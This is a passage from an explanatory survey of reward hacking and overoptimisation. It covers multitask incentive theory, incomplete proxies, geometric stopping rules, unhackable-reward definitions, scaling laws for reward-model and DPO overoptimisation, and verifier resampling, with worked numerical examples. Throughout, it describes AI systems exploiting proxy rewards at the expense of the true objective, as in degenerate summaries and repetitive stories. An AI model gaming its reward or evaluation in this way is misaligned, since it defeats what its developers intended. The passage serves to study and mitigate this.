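The subscripts on C mark second derivatives of the cost, and their ratio is the amount of unmeasured effort that the worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort. The employer gains B₁ from that extra unit and loses B₂ times whatever it displaces. Suppose each extra unit displaces half a unit and B₁ is 1. If B₂ is also 1, the best bonus is 0.5. If B₂ is 2, the best bonus is zero, even though the measured work is valuable and the measure has no error. If B₂ is 3, the formula gives −0.5, so the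 employer would like to penalise measured output. Since workers can usually do less without losing anything, such a penalty may be impractical, in which case the best choice is to pay no bonus. Measurement error and the worker's dislike of risk shrink the bonus towards zero but do not change its sign.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result, with the example of home renovation. A homeowner can check whether a contractor finishes on time, but cannot easily measure courtesy or attention to detail. The result assumes that an hour of effort is equally tiring whichever task it goes to, that the contractor will willingly work some hours for a fixed fee, and that the job is worthless if the unmeasured tasks get no attention. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then draws all the contractor's effort to punctuality, because effort elsewhere earns no bonus. For example, suppose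 the job's value is √(t₁t₂), where t₁ and t₂ are the hours spent on punctuality and on the unmeasured tasks, and the contractor willingly works ten hours. A fixed fee with an even split produces a value of 5, while any punctuality bonus produces a value of zero.

This sudden collapse depends on the contractor having no preference between the two kinds of work. Under weaker assumptions the loss can disappear. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking skills, C₁₂ is negative, and the employer should pay a larger bonus than if the tasks were unrelated. The loss also depends on the model's assumption that teachers do some unmeasured work without being paid for it, since otherwise a bonus would have none to draw away. An employer may also be able to split the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the remaining tasks to another with weak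 ones.

Some evidence from firms fits the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics companies, where difficulty in measuring individual salespeople's sales was the best predictor of whether a company employed its own sales force or used independent agents. In fast food, franchise holders paid at most 10% of sales in royalties, while managers of otherwise similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. The theory explains this difference by ownership, since franchise holders bear the loss if they neglect the restaurant's long-term value and salaried managers do not. These patterns are consistent with firms avoiding such losses, but they do not show how large the losses would have been.

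Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI systems. Their system divides limited effort among several qualities, but its evaluation covers only some of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how much the evaluation, rather than the true objective, drives the system's behaviour. They prove that the system's allocation of effort always falls short of the best one, and conclude that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium that no patch to the evaluation will remove.

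However, the shortfall need not be a loss relative to the start. In the ten-hours example, with λ at one half and equal weights on both kinds of work, the model predicts eight counted hours and two uncounted ones. The true value is then 4.24, which is below the best possible 4.47 but the same as at the start. In Neth's terms, the theorem guarantees an ideal loss, but there may or may not be an actual loss.

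### When the proxy leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when the loss has no limit. They model the state of the world as a list of attributes, and a person always prefers more of each. A resource constraint determines which combinations are possible, and lowering one attribute always frees resources for another. The person gives an AI system a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the system keeps raising the proxy score.

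Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The designers included only revenue and engagement in the proxy because these are easier to measure. The table shows what happens if the platform starts with revenue and engagement at 3 each and puts all its other resources into diversity and well-being.

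| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.81 |
| 4 | 5.83 | 8 | 19.66 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 10 | 20.00 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 14 | 16.00 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The turning point is at 5. At 6 the platform is still better off than when it began, but at 7 it is well below its starting level. The damage comes late and quickly because each extra unit of revenue takes more from the other attributes than the last. Here the loss stops at 14.14, since pushing diversity below zero would not free any resources.

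Without such a floor, the loss can grow without limit. Suppose that, for every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is *compact*, meaning roughly that a large enough move in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or has utility below u. By the main theorem, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising the proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below, however low u is.

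The proof starts from the state in the set with the highest proxy score, which exists because the set is compact. From there, the system can lower the omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute. This raises the proxy score above that of every state in the set, so the new state must lie outside the set and have utility below u. A system that keeps raising the proxy will eventually pass the highest score in the set, and its utility is below u from then on.

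Suppose that utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), that x + y cannot exceed zero, and that the proxy is x. The best state is x = y = 0, with a utility of −2. At x = 3 and y = −3, utility is about −20, and at x = 5 and y = −5 it is about −148. If y could not fall below −1, raising x would lower utility to about −3.1 at worst.

The guarantee of ruin also depends on compactness. If a unit of x is always worth two and a unit of y always worth one, under the same constraint, then moving resources from y to x helps without limit, and the incomplete proxy x is harmless. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that decreasing returns are the usual source of trouble, because a trade that is worthwhile at first becomes harmful. They also prove the converse, that if the sets are not all compact, at least one incomplete proxy is not guaranteed to lead to ruin.

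One remedy is to limit the system's impact. If the system leaves every attribute that the proxy omits at its present level, any gain in a suitably designed proxy is an equal gain in utility. This is hard because the system has to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed for it.

Another remedy is to let the person update the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the system might destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the next update, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system reduces omitted attributes only as far as it needs to in order to increase rewarded ones. The person can then reward the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, the utility gained per unit of resources. On the platform, revenue and engagement start with about twice the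 sensitivity of the other attributes, so it makes sense to reward them. When all four attributes are at 5, their sensitivities are equal and the optimisation should stop.

This works only if the system changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. If the person also keeps the attributes outside the proxy fixed, and at each update rewards only the most and least sensitive attributes, the process reaches the best possible state. But someone has to judge how much each attribute currently matters, including community well-being, which the paper describes as extremely hard to measure.

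A proxy that leaves nothing out can still be harmful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses one that also gives a small reward for a useful intermediate stage. In its main example, the agent earns a large reward M for reaching the goal, then spends a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy adds M/20 for each time step at the intermediate stage. If the wait lasts a thousand time steps, reaching the goal earns only about M/1,000 per time step, so the policy with the highest proxy reward stays at the intermediate stage and never reaches the goal. The loss disappears if the wait is short or the mistaken reward is small enough compared with the average reward from reaching the goal.

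### Meeting the edge of what is possible

The edge of the circle in the earlier example has a counterpart in reinforcement learning. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving later steps less weight. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point. A policy's expected reward is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that action in that situation, so every reward function corresponds to a direction, and a policy earns more reward the further its point lies in that direction. The achievable points form a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never choose at random.

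Training usually begins somewhere inside the polytope and moves roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, both rise as long as the path stays inside. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face. The new direction still raises the proxy, but it may lower the true reward.

Suppose, in two dimensions, that the proxy points due east, the true reward points 45 degrees north of east, and the path meets a face whose perpendicular points 30 degrees north of east. The path then slides along the face, 60 degrees south of east, and each unit of distance adds 0.5 to the proxy and takes 0.26 from the true reward. If the true reward had pointed only 20 degrees north of east, the same movement would have added 0.17 to it. The true reward falls only if its angle to the proxy is larger than the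 angle between the proxy and the face's perpendicular. Each time the path bends, it has met a face closer to perpendicular to the proxy's direction, so the proxy gains less per unit of distance and a smaller angle between proxy and true reward can cause a fall. The danger therefore grows with optimisation pressure.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this geometry. Suppose a developer knows that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. If the proxy's direction has length one, the developer should stop as soon as the proxy gains less than sin θ per unit of distance. Until then, no reward function within that angle can have fallen. In the example, θ is 45 degrees and sin θ is 0.71, so the developer should stop at the face, because a gain of 0.5 is below that threshold.

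The rule is designed for the worst case. If the true reward had pointed 45 degrees south of east, sliding along the face would have raised it by 0.97 per unit of distance. A developer who knows only the angle can't tell the two cases apart and has to give up this gain to rule out the loss. If the developer underestimates θ, the guarantee no longer holds. If θ is zero, the proxy and the true reward rank all policies alike, so the rule isn't needed.

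Karwowski and colleagues tested how common the effect is in small artificial environments, including grids, grids with a cliff, branching trees and worlds with random transitions. They made each proxy by blending a randomly drawn true reward with a second random reward in varying proportions. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell as optimisation pressure increased. They call the effect pervasive, though it was absent in about four experiments out of five. The 19.3% includes every fall from the peak, however small, so the share of experiments in which the true reward ended below its starting level can be no higher than that. The effect was stronger for proxies further from the true reward and for agents that gave more weight to the future, while the number of states made little difference.

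The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost on average between 10% (in random worlds) and 44% (in grids with a cliff) of the true reward. The median loss in the random worlds was only about 0.1%, so a minority of runs accounted for most of the average. Karwowski and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the runs in which a fall had occurred. According to that line, stopping early gains more than it loses when the fall it prevents is more than about a fifth of the whole range of true reward, although individual runs varied widely. When the likely fall is small, stopping early can therefore do more harm than the overoptimisation it prevents.

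A better option may be to get a more accurate estimate of the true reward at the stopping point, correct the proxy and continue optimising. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this procedure reaches the best policy if the estimates can be made as accurate as necessary. It resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's updates, except that the developer uses the geometry to determine when the next update is due.

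### Proxies that can never mislead

To avoid this, developers might look for a proxy that never conflicts with the true objective. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy *hackable* if, for some pair of policies, the proxy ranks one higher and the true reward ranks the other higher. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising it can never lower the true reward.

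Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the ignored kitchen is worth only 1 and so can't outweigh a rewarded room. A proxy can also safely ignore some differences in value. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives each room 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, though they are worth only 2.5.

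These proxies are no longer safe once the robot may act at random. For example, the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom ranks two policies in the wrong order. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and nothing otherwise has an average proxy score of 0.5 and an average true value of 0.5, while a policy that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 1.

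Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If policies can vary continuously, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score. When two reward functions point in different directions, moving in some direction through the polytope raises one and lowers the other. Any policy with room to move a little in every direction can therefore be changed slightly in that direction. The result also holds for policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, and for policies that are nearly free of randomness.

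More proxies are safe when the list of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues concluded that a useful unhackable proxy then always exists, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that their proof overlooked: the policies' points must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, the points always lie on one line, and any proxy that scores the policies differently must rank them either as the true reward does or in reverse.

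The definition is so strict that it counts any reversal, however small or unlikely to arise in training. It also counts harmless cases, such as a policy that scores low on the proxy but very high on the true objective. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Nearly every proxy in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments was hackable in this sense, yet the true reward fell in only about a fifth of them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead counts reward hacking only when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the policy it started from.

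Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice. They still advise developers to train a policy on learned rewards in a safe setting, then check the policy itself before deployment, because a high score does not guarantee a good policy.

Even with a correct reward, a system can make things worse if it plans with a faulty model of the world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies systems that predict the effects of their actions and choose the plan with the highest predicted reward. If the predictions are wrong, the system may rank a worse plan above a better one. The paper proves that such reversals are almost unavoidable when policies can vary continuously. With a finite list of policies, the conditions that guarantee a useful unhackable reward do not guarantee a safe but imperfect model of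 the world.

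## Where is the turning point when a model is optimised against a reward model?

Finding the turning point requires optimising a model against a reward model and checking its answers along the way, because a proof that a proxy can conflict with the true objective doesn't show how far developers can push the proxy before quality falls. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports an experiment in which language models trained to summarise Reddit posts were optimised to different degrees against a reward model. Hired labellers then compared the results with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with more optimisation the labellers' ratings fell, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with their preferences.

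Each point on that curve takes many new human judgements, so mapping the curve in detail would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a gold model and made the first detailed measurement of the turning point.

### A gold model in place of people

The gold model was a reward model with 6 billion parameters (a neural network's adjustable numbers). A language model wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model marked the better answer in each pair. Gao and colleagues held back a tenth of the 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the policy's answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

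They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averages zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one. So a gold score of 1 means the average answer is one standard deviation better than the starting policy's average. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

To describe the curves, they used d = √KL, because KL divergence grows roughly as the square of how far a policy has shifted. For best-of-n, the gold reward R followed

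R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R = d(α − β log d).

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and the method, and must be fitted to data. (This β is unrelated to the weight on a KL penalty, which is usually also written β.) Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per question, or about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

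### Where the two curves peak

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. The turning point is therefore at

d = α/(2β),

and the gold reward there is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The reward is back to zero, its starting level, at twice the peak distance, or four times as many nats.

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero at

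d = exp(α/β − 1).

The reward at the peak is β times the peak distance. It returns to its starting level at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times as many nats. The formula fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

The exponential makes forecasts for reinforcement learning much more sensitive to errors in the coefficients. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at 7.4 nats, but if β is really 0.4, the peak is at 20 nats. In the best-of-n formula, the same change in β would increase the number of nats at the peak by only 56%. A developer who fits the reinforcement learning curve to its early, rising part can therefore predict the next stretch fairly well and still get the turning point badly wrong.

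### What the last samples are worth

Both curves are flat near their peaks. At 80% of the peak distance, best-of-n already gives 96% of the highest possible reward, whatever α and β are. But the number of answers grows exponentially with the number of nats, so gaining the last 4% can require many more answers. The table shows this for invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Answers drawn, n | KL divergence (nats) | Distance d | True reward R | Gain per extra answer since the row above |
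|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 0.003 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 0.0005 |
| 1,407 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.00004 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 1.22 | −0.000003 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −0.000001 |

The turning point is at about 1,407 answers, where the true reward is 1.25. Drawing 147 answers gives 1.20, so the other 1,260 add 0.05, or about 0.00004 each on average. Of these two options, 147 is the better choice if drawing each extra answer uses resources worth more than 0.00004 units of true reward.

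The best number of answers may lie in between, depending on how much one more answer must add to the true reward to be worth generating. At 147 answers, one more still adds about 0.00034, so it is worth continuing for a while if the required gain is smaller than that. If the required gain is 0.0001, the best stopping point is about 300 answers, with a true reward of 1.23. If it is 0.001, the best stopping point is about 74. These figures apply only to the invented coefficients, and a developer would have to estimate the curve for the task at hand.

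Going past the turning point does little damage in this example. The reward is slightly lower at 60,000 answers than at 100, and it would take about 200 billion answers for it to fall back to its starting level. Long before then, the wasted computing time would be a much bigger loss than the fall in quality.

Stopping short of the peak saves less work in reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the number of nats grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Stopping at 80% of the peak distance therefore saves only about a fifth of the steps, compared with nine tenths of the answers in the table. The formula gives 98% of the peak reward at that distance, and stopping there also leaves a margin in case the peak comes earlier than expected.

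The formula that converts the number of answers to nats gives an upper bound. Beirami and colleagues prove that its error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. For 1,407 answers, this guarantees an error below 0.1 nats only if no answer has a probability above about one in 40 million. A larger error would not affect the number of answers at the turning point, because Gao and colleagues used the same formula to convert their measurements to nats, and converting back cancels the error.

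### What moves the turning point

Larger proxies gave a higher and later peak. In the reinforcement learning runs, α was almost the same for every proxy size, and β fell smoothly as proxies grew. Gao and colleagues suggest that α reflects regressional effects (selection for ordinary noise), while β mostly reflects extremal effects, where the policy writes answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers.

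More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. Random guessing gives a prediction error (log loss) of 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons reduced it to 0.686, and going through them four times reduced it to 0.684. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

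The size of the policy mattered less than expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started at a higher level. But both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The forum summary *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes this evidence, from only two policy sizes, as very preliminary.

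A KL penalty acted like early stopping. It made training settle at a smaller distance, but the gold reward at any given distance was no better than without the penalty. The proxy score at that distance was higher, so the penalty widened the gap between the proxy score and the gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings, and a penalty can do more in other settings.

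Distance in nats is a poor way to compare optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning took far more nats than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to decline from it. A policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, which adds nats without affecting either score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A limit in nats that works for one method may therefore be quite wrong for another.

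They also used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new comparisons and retraining the proxy during reinforcement learning. If the policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh proxy for each, and the coefficients stay the same, the final reward is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The turning point is then k times as far away and k times as high. This can't continue forever, because the formula breaks down at short distances. Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction.

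### The same curve without a separate reward model

Many developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on pairs of answers. The best-known method is *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO. For each pair, training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one, compared with their probabilities under the starting policy. The policy implies a reward for every answer, equal to a constant times log[π(a)/π₀(a)], where π is the policy and π₀ is the starting policy. Removing the separate reward model does not necessarily prevent overoptimisation.

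Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that direct alignment algorithms also have a turning point. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of KL constraint. GPT-4 then judged how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as the models moved further from the starting policy. With loose constraints, the models generally did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, so training for the usual full pass made them worse.

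The smallest model moved furthest from its starting policy, and its performance began to decline almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to overoptimisation and showed little or none when trained with IPO. Penalising length, which DPO is known to exploit, did not remove the decline.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The measurements therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as d increases, but they don't show which formula is right. If the two formulas are fitted only to the early part of the curve, they can imply very different turning points.

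Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that nobody compared. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain two comparisons between the first and second, with each winning once. If the starting policy gives these two equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. The trained policy could give each of them 50%, or it could give each of them 1% and the third answer, which nobody judged, 98%. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible texts, so a great many policies fit the judgements equally well. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

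The decline did not show up in the usual training statistics. Among models of the same size, neither a lower training loss nor more accurate ranking of held-out pairs by implied reward predicted better summaries. A developer therefore has to judge the new answers directly to find the turning point.

A reward model's accuracy can also be a poor guide to how well it trains a policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories with online DPO, in which a judge model compares fresh pairs of the policy's answers throughout training. The judges learned from a gold judge with 32 billion parameters. Some reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained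 by the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak in the gold judge's ratings. Within one series of reasoning judges, a version with 79.2% accuracy also trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 501 between steps 320 and 460. The ratings use a scale from chess, on which a drop of that size means the gold judge would prefer the earlier policy's story about 85% of the time. The judge used in training would prefer the later policy's story about 72% of the time. Part of the drop in the gold rating may be fluctuation between readings, since it was still 577 at step 450.

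Larger policies peaked sooner under the reasoning judge. A policy with 8 billion parameters peaked near step 130, one with 4 billion near step 320, and smaller ones near the end of training. Gao and colleagues found no such effect. Their two policies peaked at almost the same number of nats, and the larger one covered fewer nats per step, so if anything it took more steps to peak. Raychev and colleagues had only one run for each combination.

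### How well does a gold model represent people?

In most of these experiments, the true objective is a score from another model, called the gold model. Researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy because human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully, and the difference in size imitates this, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains. The experiments therefore measure how far a small model's scores depart from a large one's. They leave out the difference between the large model's scores and what people want, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work.

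One of their examples shows how large that difference can be. They asked a policy what is full of holes but still holds water, and ranked its answers with a small proxy. The highest-ranked of ten answers was a sponge, which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. The highest-ranked of 1,000 was a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and the highest-ranked of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Going from ten samples to 30,000 therefore raised the gold score but replaced the correct answer with a wrong one.

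Raychev and colleagues found a similar problem in their stories. In one setting where the verdict-only judge seemed to have trained the better policy, 94% of that policy's stories at its peak rating began with the same line. When they asked a different model to compare the best stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge, it preferred those trained with the verdict-only judge in only 42 of 80 cases.

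Simulated annotators can hide the turning point. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) describes a simulator in which language models replace paid annotators. The win rate rose and then fell as optimisation continued, both with human annotators and with a pool of 13 simulated annotators whose labels the researchers had partly scrambled. With a single GPT-4 annotator, the win rate did not fall, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than reinforcement learning, contrary to the human results. Yet this annotator agreed with the human majority more often than the simulated pool did.

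The researchers' explanation is that people label inconsistently. A human label differed from the majority of three about 35% of the time, and a GPT-4 label about 10% of the time. Inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which is easier to exploit. Gao and colleagues' labels had no such noise, because their gold model always labelled the answer it scored higher as the better one. If the explanation is right, a reward model trained on the same number of human labels would probably reach its turning point earlier than theirs did. The rise and fall also appeared in the summarisation experiment with human judges, so it is not an artefact of simulation, but that experiment does not provide coefficients that developers could use elsewhere.

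### How much optimisation can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons help, but had no simple formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They show that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the gain in true reward is at most of order √min(log M, K). Once K exceeds about log M, the number of comparisons sets this bound, and a larger budget no longer raises it.

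In their model, every possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A question makes each answer relevant with probability p, so a larger p means that comparisons made for one question are more useful for others. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards. The optimised policy sees the results of M comparisons, chosen in advance, and may move an average of K nats away from the starting policy. Aouad and colleagues prove that its average gain cannot exceed

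σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof has one part for each limit. For the KL budget, it uses a general inequality between two policies. For any quantity f, the average of f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. Let f be t times the amount by which an answer's reward exceeds the mean, where t is any positive number. Because rewards are normal, the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

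gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The limit set by the data comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which 2pM are relevant to a given question on average. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The policy therefore can't do better than pick the best relevant answer that appeared in a comparison. The best of N draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average, and a similar calculation that allows for a varying number of relevant answers gives a bound of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

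Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this limit. Their method compares every pair among about √(2M) answers, which uses up the M comparisons and gives the complete ranking of those answers. It then draws about e^K of the relevant ones at random and chooses the highest-ranked. For large budgets, the gain approaches σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}). Taking the square root of M halves its logarithm, so the guaranteed gain is smaller than the upper limit by a factor of at most about √2. The same result holds when the comparisons contain random errors, although getting near the limit then takes more comparisons.

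The benefit of more data therefore grows very slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by 40%, and doubling to 600,000 raises it by less than 3% more. The gain from that doubling is real, but it may be too small to justify the cost of the extra labels.

Aouad and colleagues advise setting the KL budget K near log(pM), because a smaller budget leaves possible gains unused and a larger one risks overoptimisation. With M = 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, log(pM) is 8 nats, or roughly 8,000 answers per question under best-of-n. But the guarantee stops improving at log(p√(2M)), which is about 2 nats, or 20 answers. The proofs do not show where between 20 and 8,000 answers further search stops being useful, and no one knows p for a real set of questions.

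The theory also leaves open whether the reward eventually declines, because it only sets an upper bound on the gain, and the reward could level off when that bound stops rising. In the construction that comes close to the bound, the proxy is the posterior mean, as in Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse, so a larger budget cannot do harm. The risk beyond log(pM) comes from the imperfect reward models that developers train in practice, and the evidence for it is experimental.

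Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and they paired these into 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in all. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, adding all of a prompt's comparisons together. They then applied best-of-n with each proxy to 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

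For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak reward, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The results were similar when the researchers gave high-scoring answers more weight instead of picking only the best, and when they randomly reversed about a third of the labels.

The evidence for the square root is weaker. A straight line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than √log M. The two are hard to tell apart because log M ranged only from 6.4 to 12.6, where √log M is almost linear in log M. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, √log M fitted better, and the difference was statistically significant but small. The gold scores were visibly not normal at four of the prompts, so the formula seems to hold somewhat beyond its assumptions.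 Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested it with human preferences, or with policies that change during training.

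## How many attempts are worth making when wrong answers have a price?

Best-of-n always returns an answer, however poor the candidates are. Many systems that write programs or solve mathematics problems instead generate one answer and try again if a verifier rejects it. Researchers call this *resampling*. If every try fails, the system can return nothing and leave the task to a person. This is often better than returning a wrong answer, since a program with a hidden bug can do more harm than no program.

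### A single task

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, no answer is worth 0, and each false positive costs C. On a given task, each try has a chance a of producing an answer that is right and accepted, and a chance w of producing one that is wrong and accepted. A try therefore ends the search with probability s = a + w. The system makes up to N tries and returns the first accepted answer. The verifier accepts something with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ, and the accepted answer is right with probability a/s and wrong with probability w/s, whichever try produced it. The net value is

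(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ) · (a − Cw)/s.

The number of tries, N, appears only in the first factor, which is positive and grows with N, so N never changes the sign. If a is greater than Cw, every extra try helps. If a is smaller, every try, including the first, adds to the expected loss. A task is therefore worth attempting only when a/w, the odds that an accepted answer is right, exceeds C.

Including the cost of computing doesn't change this pattern, because each try on a given task has the same expected value however many have failed before it. If each try costs c, the expected number of tries is (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)/s, and the net value is the same formula with a − Cw − c in place of a − Cw.

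### Easy and hard tasks together

The best number of tries is finite when a system faces a mix of easy and hard tasks and can't tell them apart. Suppose the system solves half its tasks with probability 0.8 per try and the other half with probability 0.02. The verifier accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, and C is 1. An easy task has a = 0.8 and w = 0.02, so it is well worth attempting. A hard task has a = 0.02 and w = 0.098, so 83% of its accepted answers are wrong.

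| Tries allowed, N | Tasks with an accepted answer | Right answers | Wrong answers | Net value per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 41% | 6% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 59% | 49% | 10% | 0.39 |
| 3 | 65% | 51% | 14% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 86% | 55% | 31% | 0.24 |
| No limit | 100% | 57% | 43% | 0.15 |

Net value peaks at two tries, because a third adds about two right answers and nearly four wrong ones per hundred tasks. The acceptance rate, the proxy score here, still rises to 100%. The share of right answers also keeps rising, so anyone who counts only right answers will miss the peak.

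Failed tries are evidence that a task is hard. The chance that it is easy is 50% before the first try, 17% after one failure and 4% after two, so most third tries are on hard tasks, where the answer is more likely to be wrong.

The best number of tries in this example depends on C. Two tries are best when C is between about 0.54 and 1.80, and one is best when C is between about 1.80 and 6.9. Above that, the system should not attempt the tasks at all. If C is below about 0.20, even the hard tasks are worth attempting, and there is no limit to the useful number of tries. At C = 1, a second try after a failed first has an expected gain of about 0.07, so it is worth making only if the computing costs less than that.

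A system that could recognise the hard tasks would skip them and keep trying the easy ones, which would raise the net value per task from 0.39 to about 0.48. Skipping the hard tasks could also save computing time. *Give Up to Get More* (2026), a study of how to divide attempts among tasks, found that models wrote longer outputs on inputs they solved less often.

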